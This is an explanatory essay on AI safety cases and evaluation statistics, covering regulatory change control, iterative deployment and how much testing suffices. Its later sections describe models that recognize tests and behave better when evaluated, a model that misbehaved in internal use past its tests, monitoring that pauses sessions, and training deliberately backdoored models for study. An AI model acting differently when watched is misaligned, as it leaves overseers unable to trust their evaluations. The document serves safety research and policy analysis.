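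The guidelines also say that if someone discovers a problem that might void a case, such as a new security hole, the company must immediately start its plan for pausing every affected run. A run should also pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert in time. Phoenix's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), another Chinese report, adds that OpenAI wants to be able to trace everything a misaligned model has been used for, such as generating data or grading other models, so that it can undo the effects.

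In some ways, a training run suits a safety case better than a public release. The company knows which model it is training, who works on it, which tools the model has and which sandbox it runs in, so the company can state the scope quite precisely. But the model keeps changing during the run, so evidence from the first week may not apply to the model in the fourth.

The written dissent and the duty to answer it directly counter confirmation bias, and they would have been useful on the Nimrod. But everyone with a veto works for OpenAI. The guidelines partly make up for this by opening the documents to internal oversight bodies, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, and by giving auditors enough access to check them. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them and expected to revise them within weeks.

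The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) covers the departure of David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches. In an essay in *The Atlantic* on October 3, Robinson argued that OpenAI rushes between launches with too little room for care, and he blamed the company's culture rather than a missing rule. OpenAI says it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. If Robinson is right, the executives who hold the vetoes are under the same pressure to launch as everyone else.

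## The view that safety is maintained and never finished

A safety case no longer covers a model once the developer retrains it or people start using it in a new way. Some engineers conclude that safety work is upkeep, which ends only when people stop using the system. Software engineers held a version of this view decades before large language models existed.

### Lehman's two kinds of program

Meir Lehman, who had studied the growth of IBM's OS/360 operating system, distinguished several types of program in *Programs, Life Cycles, and Laws of Software Evolution* (1980). A specification completely defines what an S-type program must do. For example, a program that finds the lowest common multiple of two whole numbers is correct if it meets its specification, and will still be correct in a hundred years. An E-type program does a job in the world and becomes part of the world it models. Once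 an airport installs new air traffic software, controllers change how they work and airlines may schedule more flights, so the programmers' original description of the airport goes out of date.

Lehman's law of continuing change holds that an E-type program becomes less and less useful unless people keep adapting it. His uncertainty principle, from the late 1980s, is more relevant to safety. It holds that the outcome of running such a program in the real world is inherently uncertain, and that nobody can know exactly where the uncertainty lies. The world has endless details and a program is finite, so programmers leave out nearly all of the details, and each omission amounts to an assumption that the detail doesn't matter. The handbrake controller's designers made such an assumption about air conditioning. Other assumptions are true when programmers make them and become false later.

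A general-purpose language model in public use is E-type, even if its developer never changes it again. Frozen weights make it a fixed mathematical function, which can make it look S-type, but people judge it by whether its answers are true, lawful and harmless, not by whether it computes that function correctly. Those qualities can change while the weights stay the same. A correct answer about income tax becomes wrong when the rates change, and a model that resisted every known jailbreak in March may fail in April because somebody has posted a new one. The model also changes its own surroundings, for instance when teachers stop setting essays because students can generate them.

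This doesn't prove that its safety must decay. The law of continuing change concerns usefulness, and a program can become less useful while remaining just as safe. As prices rise, the payment gateway's daily limit will cover fewer of the company's bills, but the gateway will still enforce that limit. The gateway's rule is S-type, although the business around it is E-type. The uncertainty principle is the better argument for upkeep, since it applies to every assumption in the gateway's proof, such as the agent having no other way to spend money.

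### Approving changes in advance

Medical regulators regulate some products whose makers want to keep retraining them. Under a law that Congress passed in December 2022, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a predetermined change control plan together with a device, and the manufacturer may then make the planned changes without applying again. In its final guidance on AI software, first issued in December 2024, the FDA asks for a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The protocol covers how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the software, measure its performance and release the update.

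Suppose a company sells software that looks for collapsed lungs in adults' chest X-rays. Its plan allows retraining on images from more hospitals if the new version still finds at least 95% of collapsed lungs and raises false alarms on at most 10% of healthy patients.

| What happens | What the company may do |
|---|---|
| The retrained software finds 96% and raises false alarms on 8% | Release it under the plan |
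| The retrained software finds only 93% | Keep the old version in use |
| The company wants the software to look for tumors too | Apply for a new review |
| The company wants to use it on children, whom the plan doesn't mention | Apply for a new review |

A change outside the plan generally triggers a new review if it could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, or if it is a major change to the intended use. The FDA is in effect approving software before it exists by approving the test it will have to pass. This works because the software performs one task and its maker can count the mistakes.

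The FDA recommends that a plan contain a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify and validate. A developer who retrains a general-purpose model to write better code couldn't meet that standard for the whole model, because the retraining might also affect how it answers questions about medicine, law or explosives. A company that uses the model for one job could come closer to meeting it. The bookshop, for example, might allow its customer-service agent to move to a new version of the model if the agent answers 98% of a set of order questions correctly and specialists still can't get it to reveal another customer's details.

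### Indicators that test a safety case in use

UL 4600, a safety standard for automated vehicles first published in 2020, also deals with changes that nobody planned. A company that follows it writes a safety case and attaches safety performance indicators to the claims. Koopman, the main author of the standard's original proposal, describes an indicator as a measurement with a threshold. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the company has evidence that the corresponding claim is false, even if nobody has been hurt.

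Suppose a robotaxi company claims that its cars lose track of a pedestrian for more than half a second in at most one of every 10,000 encounters. In a month with 50,000 encounters, a fleet exactly at that limit would lose track five times on average. If the failures are independent, the number N follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of c or more is

P(N ≥ c) = 1 − Σ e⁻⁵ 5ᵏ / k!, summing over k from 0 to c − 1

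If the claim is true, an alarm set at six failures would still go off in about 38% of months, and an alarm set at 11 in only about 1.4%. If the cars have 14 failures in a month, bad luck is an unlikely explanation. The engineers have to look for a cause, such as a software update or a new style of winter coat, and either fix the cars or withdraw the claim and reconsider everything that depends on it.

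The higher threshold also makes real problems easier to miss. If the cars failed 50% more often than the company claimed, they would average 7.5 failures a month, but in about 86% of months there would be too few to trigger an alarm set at 11. The company could collect data over a longer period, but more pedestrians would encounter the faulty cars before anyone noticed.

An indicator also requires a way to detect the failures it counts. A car company can check recordings to see whether a pedestrian was there all along. A developer that counts how often its language model helps with a crime may depend on another model to find those conversations. If the second model misses them all, the indicator stays at zero and the claim appears to be true.

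### Update duties in the EU code

The European Union now expects developers of the most capable general-purpose models to keep reassessing them. Its AI Act requires these developers to manage systemic risks, such as large-scale cyberattacks or loss of human control. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a voluntary way to comply. Companies that sign it commit to assessing and reducing risks throughout a model's life, though the amount of work varies over time.

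| When | What the company does |
|---|---|
| At trigger points it chooses in advance, based for example on time, training compute or who has access | Lighter tests, which may be automated |
| Before the model goes on the market, and again when something materially undermines its reasons for accepting the risks | A full assessment: identify and analyze the risks, decide whether they are acceptable and, if not, add safeguards and reassess |
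| At least every 12 months, or sooner if it has grounds to think its safety framework is no longer adequate | A review of the framework and of how well it has followed it |

Each company also writes a model report for the EU's AI Office on how it has assessed and reduced the risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* gives three examples of what could require an update: further training that materially changes the model's capabilities, new uses or integrations that materially increase the risk, and a serious incident. If a company deliberately makes a change that calls for an update, the code requires it to complete the new assessment before putting the changed model on the market.

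Every six months, OpenAI also decides whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model meets the code's test for being similarly safe or safer. Because this check applies only to the most capable models, it may lapse for an older model that millions of people still use, though the duty to respond to a material change remains.

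"Material" has no numerical threshold. If the share of jailbreak attempts that succeed rises from 1% to 3%, the developer could call this a small change or a tripling. Samwald and colleagues give some guidance in their rules for reviewing a company's framework, where example grounds for a review include safeguards that have become materially less effective and serious incidents or near misses involving similar models. A company might therefore have to reconsider its own safety measures because of a competitor's accident. But it still makes the first judgment itself, whereas the X-ray company has agreed a figure with its regulator in advance.

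The duties took effect on August 2, 2025, and according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), enforcement began a year later. Developers have until August 2, 2027 to comply for models they released before the rules took effect. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed some of its rules for high-risk AI systems until December 2027 or August 2028, but the EU went ahead with enforcement for general-purpose models.

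*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the European Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine a company up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In a statement that accompanies the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of the code asked the Commission to review it regularly, for example every two years.

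### OpenAI's case for iterative deployment

OpenAI calls its version of this view iterative deployment. The company releases a model, learns from how people use it, and improves the model and its safeguards. *How we think about safety and alignment*, which OpenAI published in early 2025, bases this policy on a prediction about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. OpenAI now expects AGI to develop through a series of steadily more useful systems, so it thinks the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. In that case, it writes, deployment "aids rather than opposes safety". OpenAI once expected AGI to arrive in a sudden jump, which developers could prepare for only by treating today's weaker models with far more caution than they seemed to need.

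Gradual releases also give society time to adapt, and they show developers how people use a model. After OpenAI opened its models to outside developers in June 2020, it found that misuse often took different forms from the ones it had feared most.

The best evidence for this view comes from OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI let some of its staff use the model under monitoring, and it misbehaved in ways the company's tests had missed. OpenAI cut off access and wrote new tests based on the failures. It found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, so it trained the model to remember them better. It also added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of the model's actions and can pause a session, then restored limited access. The company concluded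 that no fixed set of tests can cover every behavior.

This is persuasive evidence that real use exposes problems that tests miss. It also supports starting with a few users. OpenAI could pause the model because the company controlled it and only its own staff were using it. A public release would also have revealed the failures, but it would have subjected far more people to them, and finding the failures would not have ensured that anyone could undo the harm.

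OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, divides the company's safety work on later models into three stages. During research, the company keeps models in sandboxes. When its own staff start using a model, the company tests the model's alignment and monitors it closely. At public release, it adds protections against large-scale misuse and misalignment. The company also has procedures for responding to incidents and disclosing them.

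*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, gives some details of the first stage. OpenAI trains models in an environment with no internet connection, and the work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. The company can also stop the output of models in research within 35 seconds of an order to do so. Engineers can test and meet that exact requirement, but the 35 seconds don't include the time it takes someone to notice a problem.

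### The dispute over GPT-2

OpenAI's example of excessive caution was GPT-2, a language model it announced in February 2019. The company at first withheld the full model because people might misuse it, and let a few news outlets try a demo. Many academic researchers thought the danger was exaggerated, and some suspected a publicity stunt. OpenAI later released a partial version, then the full model months later. In its 2025 post, OpenAI attributed this caution to its old belief that AGI would arrive suddenly.

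Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who took part in the discussions about GPT-2, accused the company of rewriting its history. *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) quotes him as saying that none of the caution depended on expecting a sudden jump. Brundage argued that the release was an early example of iterative deployment, because OpenAI published the model in steps and shared what it learned at each one. He praised most of the company's post, but worried that it treated concerns as alarmist, and that the company would "just keep shipping", unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

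The order of events supports Brundage. A company that releases a partial version, watches what happens and then releases the rest is deploying iteratively, whatever it believes about AGI. The order of events doesn't show what everyone at OpenAI was thinking in 2019, but Brundage was there, and the post gives no evidence for its account of the motive.

The disagreement matters because iterative deployment can mean two different things. A developer might release a model to a few people and wait for evidence before letting in more, which is usually called staged deployment, or might release it to everyone and fix whatever goes wrong. OpenAI used staged deployment for both GPT-2 and its long-running model. If it comes to regard the GPT-2 release as a mistake of an earlier era, releasing to everyone and fixing problems afterward will seem more normal. Nolan notes that the 2025 post didn't mention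 staged deployment, although it did say that OpenAI might limit riskier models to trusted users.

### Releasing a model before its safety work is ready

People who believe that safety work never ends may find it easier to excuse releasing a model too early, because waiting can look pointless if no amount of testing will find every problem. But the same premise supports releasing the model to fewer people, since some undiscovered problem will probably affect whoever uses it. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, told Nolan that gradual rollouts may expose the public to harmful capabilities before developers have dealt with them. He called OpenAI's approach "reckless experimenting on the public".

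The regulated examples don't support early release, because in both, maintenance comes on top of the work needed for release. The X-ray company needs the FDA's approval before it can use its plan, and the EU code requires a full assessment before a model goes on the market. A developer who wants to replace some of the pre-release work with monitoring needs to show that monitoring will catch problems in time.

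Learning from one release also helps only if the next model fails in similar ways. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best with frequent releases and small changes, and that he was not convinced OpenAI's new systems would differ only slightly from its old ones. OpenAI accepts that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. The long-running model is an example, because OpenAI had designed its tests for models that worked on shorter tasks.

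The phrase "never finished" also conflates two claims. Somebody has to keep watching a model for as long as people use it, but it doesn't follow that the work on each version stays unfinished. A developer can complete a safety case for one version and one use, just as an airliner can be certified even though it may need repairs later. A new attack that appears a year after release gives the developer new work, but it doesn't show that anyone skipped a step before release.

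This distinction makes it possible to hold a developer to account. When a developer has to finish a stated set of safety work before releasing a version, a reviewer can check on the release day whether it did. If the work is always "in progress", the developer can always say it planned to run a missing test later.

A finished case can also list the conditions that require reopening it. When OpenAI decides that a model's risks are acceptable, it records its reasons and the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which those reasons may no longer hold. The list can't include conditions that nobody foresaw, and Lehman's uncertainty principle suggests there will be some. The developer therefore needs to investigate surprises as well as watch for the conditions it listed.

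### What a change does to earlier evidence

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that in fields such as aviation, rail and nuclear power, the justification for a system's safety mostly holds until the next design change or certification cycle. A general-purpose model can change far more often, but a change rarely makes all the earlier evidence useless. Samwald and colleagues allow companies to reuse any parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate.

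Which parts are still appropriate depends on what changed. In Zave and Jackson's terms, new weights can make the system stop meeting its specification (S). New tools let it affect more of the world, so S needs new rules and the domain knowledge (K) needs new facts. New users can make K false even though the system still meets S. The table applies this to the bookshop's agent.

| Change | Evidence the shop can no longer rely on | Evidence that survives |
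|---|---|---|
| Weights: the shop moves to a retrained model | Tests of how the old model behaved | The proof that unapproved refunds stay within the monthly limit |
| Tools: the agent can now send email | Tests showing that it can't pass information to outsiders | The same proof, if an email can't cause a refund |
| Users: the shop starts selling to companies | Failure rates from chats with private customers | Checks showing that the agent sees only the orders of the account that is logged in |

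Even the surviving evidence may no longer support the original conclusion. The checks in the last row still show that the agent retrieves orders from only one account. But the shop had assumed that each account belongs to one person, and employees of a company may start sharing an account. One of them could then ask the agent what a colleague has been buying. As on the wet runway in Warsaw, the software would work as before, but the promise to customers would be broken because the way they use accounts had changed.

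Evidence that a model can do something dangerous usually stays valid longer than evidence that it can't. Testers who fail to get a model to break into a computer might succeed next month with better tools or cleverer prompts, but better tools won't invalidate an earlier success. OpenAI therefore treats the result of a one-time capability test as a lower bound on what a model can do in real use. Retraining can remove an ability as well as add one, but it is safer to assume that a dangerous ability remains until new tests suggest otherwise.

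A measured failure rate can survive in part. Suppose the agent made a serious mistake in one of every 10,000 chats with private customers, and companies now account for a fraction u of all chats. The overall rate is

p = (1 − u) × p_old + u × p_new

where p_old is the rate for private customers and p_new is the rate for companies. If u is 20% and the agent makes a serious mistake in 1% of its chats with companies, p is 0.00208, or about 21 times the old rate. The old evidence still gives the first term, provided that private customers behave as they did before. The shop needs to test only the new kind of chat, but that could be where nearly all the mistakes are.

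After retraining a model, a developer can rerun old tests to see whether known failures have returned. OpenAI found that improving its long-running model's results on tests based on real incidents also made it behave more safely in use. But old tests are less likely to reveal new failures, and if the developer trained the model on the test questions, a good score might only mean that it learned the answers.

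The people responsible for a product may not know that anything has changed. Zhou (2026) points out in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* that a product can start behaving differently with no visible change to its own code when the model's provider releases a new version or somebody edits the documents the model searches. Lee and colleagues add that a company using another firm's model can't assume that the configuration it checked will stay the same. The bookshop could ask its provider for a fixed version of the model and run its own tests before switching. That would prevent unannounced changes to the weights, but only until the provider retired that version.

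## How much testing would be enough

The bookshop can test a new model before switching to it, but someone has to decide how many tests to run. Statistics gives an exact number if the tests are independent and resemble real use, and if somebody notices every failure. That number is small for common failures and very large for rare ones. With language models, there are good reasons to doubt each of these assumptions.

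### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of the queries it receives, and testers try n queries chosen at random. The chance that they see no failures is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If they do see none, they can reject any value of p that would have made such a clean run unlikely. By convention, "unlikely" means a chance below 5%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking natural logarithms gives

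n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the largest failure rate the testers can't reject is

p ≈ 3/n

If a model completes n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 520 clean trials, for example, the limit is about 0.6%. A model with a higher failure rate would pass such a test less than 5% of the time. This doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the true rate is below 0.6%.

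To show that a model fails less than once in a million queries, testers need about three million clean trials, or about 4.7 million if one of them fails. A large developer can run that many. But *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) points out that models in public use handle billions of queries a day. At a billion a day, a failure rate of one in a million means 1,000 failures a day. That might be tolerable if the failures are rude replies, but not if they are working instructions for a nerve agent. To show that the model fails less than once a day, the developer would need three billion clean trials.

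The developer also has to count the failed runs, because a passing run would look convincing to anyone who didn't know about them. A model that fails on average once in a million queries has a 5% chance of getting through three million without a failure. If the developer makes a trivial change after each failed run and tries again, the chance that at least one of 20 versions passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

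### Why testing wasn't enough for aircraft

Two papers from 1993 showed that testing alone could not establish the reliability that aviation demands. One of them, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considers a system that should have a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. It would run for an average of about ten billion hours, or 1.1 million years, before failing. Engineers testing 10,000 copies at once would still wait an average of 114 years to see the first failure.

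Some engineers hoped to save time by fixing each bug as it appeared and extrapolating the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment, in which a program's chance of failing on each input fell from 98% to 0.08% over six stages of debugging. If the trend continued, the program would reach the required reliability once its 23rd bug was fixed, but finding that bug would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs, the figure ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

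Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what an observer should believe after a program has run for a time t₀ without failing. If the observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the chance that the program will run for a further time t without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If an observer has no other reason to trust a program, 1,000 hours without failure give it an even chance of running another 1,000 without failing. For an even chance of a billion failure-free hours, the observer has to watch it run for a billion hours without failing first. Someone with good reasons to trust the program beforehand needs less testing, but then most of the confidence comes from those reasons rather than from the tests.

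Debugging also brings diminishing returns. For one command and control system, Littlewood and Strigini calculated that the average time between failures grew 3.6-fold while the total testing time grew almost twelvefold. Testers tend to find the faults that cause frequent failures first, so the remaining ones cause failures less often and are harder to find. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and the only direct way to find out is to run the program for a long time again.

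Language models are easier to test in one respect, because a developer can run millions of queries in parallel. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, acknowledged that cheap computing had also made very long simulated tests feasible for other software. They stressed that they had never set a fixed numerical limit on what testing could show. But they wrote that running so many simulated tests makes it more important that the simulation is faithful and that the program checking the results is correct.

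That is a serious problem for a chatbot, since nobody can read three million answers and another model usually has to mark them. If the marker notices only a share s of the failures, the upper limit becomes

p ≈ 3 / (n × s)

If the marker catches only half of the failures (s = 50%), three million apparently clean trials show only that the model fails less than twice in a million trials. The testers can't work out s from the clean run, so they have to measure it by giving the marker answers that people have already judged.

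### How far a clean run should change someone's mind

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares two possibilities: the model causes harm at an unacceptable rate, p_u, or at a lower, acceptable rate, p_s. After n clean trials, an observer should multiply the odds that the model is the unacceptable one by the likelihood ratio

Λ = [(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]ⁿ

The likelihood ratio is the probability of a test result if the model is unacceptable, divided by its probability if the model is acceptable. A ratio of 1 is no evidence either way, and a ratio near 0 is strong evidence that the model is acceptable. Suppose an unacceptable model gives harmful answers at a rate of 0.001, an acceptable one does so at a rate of 0.0005, and the model being tested gives none on the 520 prompts in AdvBench, a widely used test set. The ratio is then 0.77, so someone who initially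 saw a 50% chance that the model was unacceptable would lower that only to 44%.

For small rates, the number of clean trials needed to reach a given ratio is roughly

n ≈ −ln Λ / (p_u − p_s)

The table gives Kaur's figures for an acceptable rate that is half the unacceptable one.

| Unacceptable rate | Clean prompts needed to halve the odds | Clean prompts needed to divide the odds by 100 |
|---|---|---|
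| 1 in 100 | 138 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,386 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13,862 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 138,629 | 921,028 |

A few hundred prompts give useful evidence about a failure that happens once in 100 queries, and Kaur argues against dismissing safety benchmarks as worthless. But the largest of the eight test sets in the paper has only 2,100 prompts. Even with 100,000 prompts, a clean run can't halve the odds if the unacceptable rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur assumes the budget of 100,000. A developer who paid for three million prompts could lower that limit thirtyfold, though it might be hard to write that many truly different requests for help with a nerve agent.

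Many prompts in existing sets are variations on a few templates, so they aren't independent. If the prompts come in families of m, and answers within a family have a correlation of ρ, then n prompts are worth only about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the 520 prompts count as about 153.

Kaur also derives how low the odds that a model is unsafe must be before release. If releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, the developer should wait until those odds are at most 1 in 100. A developer who starts from even odds should use the last column of the table. The developer can therefore choose the number of tests before running any, although people will disagree about how much worse it is to release an unsafe model than to delay a safe one.

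A test needs far fewer trials if safe and unsafe models respond to it very differently. In one of Kaur's made-up examples, a team of attackers gets harmful answers from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If the team attacks a model and fails, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.9, or one ninth. After three independent failures, it is 1/729. At the rates in the AdvBench example, it would take about 4,400 ordinary prompts to provide as much evidence as a single failed attack.

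If the team also breaks 85% of safe models, its failures are much weaker evidence of safety, and even five of them divide the odds that a model is dangerous by less than eight. A high success rate therefore doesn't make an attack a good test. Each campaign also counts as one trial, however many prompts it contains, because the attackers choose each prompt after reading the previous answer. Measuring the two success rates requires trying the attack on a model known to be dangerous. Kaur writes that developers often build such models but almost never report how often their testers succeed against them.

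### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

A count of failures doesn't show how close the model came to failing on the queries it passed. For each query, Jones and colleagues estimate how often the model would give a harmful answer if asked repeatedly. The chance is tiny for most queries, but a few much riskier ones often account for most of the danger once many people use the model.

The method extrapolates from those few. Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a one-in-a-million (10⁻⁶) chance of producing a harmful answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a chance of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. Jones and colleagues found that it tends to shrink by about the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. The riskiest of 10,000 queries would then have an exponent of about 2.7, or a chance of about 1 in 460, and the riskiest of 100,000 a chance of about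 1 in 60. If Q(n) is the chance for the riskiest of n queries, the relationship is

−log Q(n) = C / nᵏ

where C and k are constants that the researchers fit to the ten riskiest queries in the test set.

They tested this on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, using up to 100,000 machine-written queries about each of 19 dangerous substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% were that close. The method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. To save computing power, in most experiments they measured the chance that a model would produce one particular harmful sentence, although it can give the same instructions in many different words.

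This method improves on counting failures because developers can use it to anticipate a danger that hasn't yet appeared in any answer. But a hundredfold extrapolation from three million tests reaches only 300 million queries, less than a third of a day's traffic for a model that receives a billion queries a day. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend further, but checking that would have required millions or billions of queries.

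They also assume the test queries and the real ones come from the same distribution. A small public trial can provide realistic queries from ordinary users, but attackers change their methods once they see what works. Kaur found that the prompts in two standard benchmarks are about three times as similar to one another as to a sample of real chats. But the real chats were mostly harmless, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks.

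### Stopping when new failures become rare

Software testers often stop when they are finding few new bugs, and statisticians have turned this into a precise rule. In "When should one stop testing software?" (1988), Siddhartha Dalal and Colin Mallows weighed the cost of more testing against the extra cost of fixing a bug after release. Suppose a day of testing costs $1,000 and a bug that reaches customers costs an extra $50,000. Testing is worth continuing as long as the testers expect to find at least one new bug every 50 days.

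This works well when a company can put a price on a typical bug. It is much less useful for a rare disaster, because the answer depends almost entirely on a cost that nobody can estimate well. A developer who estimates the harm at $50 billion instead of $50,000 should keep testing until a day's work has less than a one-in-50-million chance of finding the fault, but no test record could show that the chance was that low.

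Another approach estimates how many kinds of failure the testers haven't seen. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed the method from their wartime codebreaking, and ecologists use it to estimate how likely the next animal they catch is to belong to a new species. Marcel Böhme applied it in 2018 to fuzzing, in which a tool feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs to make it fail. If f₁ is the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once in n trials, the chance that the next trial reveals a new kind is about

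f₁ / n

Suppose testers run 100,000 prompts and sort the failures into 40 kinds, 12 of which have appeared only once. The chance that the next prompt reveals a new kind is about 12 in 100,000, or 1 in 8,300. After a million prompts, they have found 60 kinds, five of which have appeared only once, and the chance has fallen to 1 in 200,000. They might reasonably stop there, but if the model then received a billion queries a day, about 5,000 queries on the first day would produce kinds of failure they had not seen.

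Engineers can use the estimate to distinguish Koopman's two systems, which both fail about once in a million uses. After a billion uses, they would have seen each of the first system's 100 faults about ten times and almost none just once, so the estimate would be close to zero. The second system would have failed about 1,000 times, nearly always from a fault that had appeared only once, so the estimate would be about one in a million. The engineers would correctly conclude that they had hardly reduced the failure rate. But they would need a billion random uses to learn this, and the estimate doesn't measure how much damage the unseen faults would do.

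The formula also assumes that testers keep sampling in the same way. But many fuzzing tools use earlier results to choose what to try next, as do people who attack language models for a living. In 2021, Böhme, Danushka Liyanage and Valentin Wüstholz found that standard estimates greatly understate the remaining risk when fuzzing tools adapt in this way. An engineer who trusted those estimates might have to test many times longer to reach the reported level of risk.

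Meta used a falling discovery rate as a sign of progress with Llama 2, a family of language models it released in 2023. Over several rounds of attacks and retraining, the number of prompts found to make its 7-billion-parameter model break the rules fell from 1.8 to 0.45 per tester per hour. The model had probably become safer, but the rate would also have fallen if testers were running out of ideas.

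### Tests that learn from earlier results

*CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a new approach can find after old prompts have stopped working. The system uses one model to write tests, a second (the target) to answer them and a third to judge the answers. The test writer sees the earlier results, returns to areas where the target seemed weak and tries different settings or wording. The researchers compared this system with fixed prompts from existing collections.

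Adaptive tests found a higher failure rate than fixed prompts for every target model tested with both. The gap was widest for agents with simulated tools, where fixed prompts found almost no failures. In one experiment with the model Kimi K2.6, fixed prompts produced failure rates between 0% and 5.5%, depending on which model judged the answers. Adaptive tests produced rates between 8.1% and 77%.

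The system is designed to concentrate on weak spots, so these percentages don't estimate how often users will encounter a failure. They also include faults such as refusing a harmless request or stating a guess as fact. Zhang and colleagues give no confidence intervals, and the two kinds of test didn't always cover the same ground. The comparison still shows that a model with a low failure rate on familiar prompts can fail on many similar ones.

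Testing that stops when the results settle down may not have found most of what is wrong with a model. In one run of 99 tests, the first 12 covered each category of risk once and found nothing, and the first failure came on the 13th. In longer runs with GPT-5.5 writing the tests, the measured failure rate had almost stopped moving after 225 to 285 cases. But it settled at 28% when Claude Opus 4.8 was the judge and at 77% when Gemini 3.1 Pro was. Each judge's verdicts also steered the later tests, so the runs explored different weaknesses.

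### Models that recognize a test

Statistical limits also assume that the model behaves the same way in tests and in use. A model that recognizes a test might behave better, which has the same effect as a marker missing failures. Suppose it recognizes 90% of tests and never fails in those. Only 10% of the failures would appear, so s is 0.1, and three million clean trials support a limit of one in 100,000 instead of one in a million. If the model recognizes every test, a clean run sets no limit. Kaur adds that if a single strategy determines all the model's answers, the trials are no longer independent, so further tests may add very little.

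*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct recent measurement of how well models can tell tests from real use. It showed 12 models a mix of 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked yes-or-no questions about where each came from. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The score is roughly the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest overall, and the newest model from each company scored highest among that company's models. More recent models may well do better.

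A model that can recognize a test when asked may not notice one unprompted or act on it, and the evidence on whether models do is mixed. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies in which models that mentioned being tested also refused more requests and earned higher safety scores. In other experiments it cites, researchers changed how readily models complied with harmful requests by altering the internal signals associated with being tested. This is stronger evidence because it shows causation, not just correlation. However, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that a reasoning model's remarks about being tested had little effect on its behavior.

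Testers can't rely on the model to say when it knows it is being tested, either. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), researchers report that frontier models hardly ever mentioned being tested, but think the models sometimes knew. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports, citing Anthropic, that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognize the test. That was sensible, because the evaluator couldn't tell what its results implied about the model's behavior in real use.

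Testers may be able to partly correct for a model that behaves differently in tests. Hua and colleagues deliberately trained a model to do this, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved in a test as it did with real users. Their method requires access to the inside of the model, which most outside testers don't have. It may also work less well on a model that picked up the habit in ordinary training.

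### Experiments that would settle more of this

The most useful missing evidence is how often good testers miss a dangerous model. Developers could train some models with a hidden dangerous behavior, including a few that suppress it when they recognize a test, and mix them with similar models that lack it. Testers would then examine all the models without knowing which were dangerous. The results would provide the two success rates in Kaur's formula. If testers caught 90% of the dangerous models and wrongly flagged 10% of the others, a few independent examinations could support a strong claim. If they caught only half and still wrongly flagged 10%, an examination that found nothing would cut the odds that a model is dangerous by less than half, from 1:1 to 5:9.

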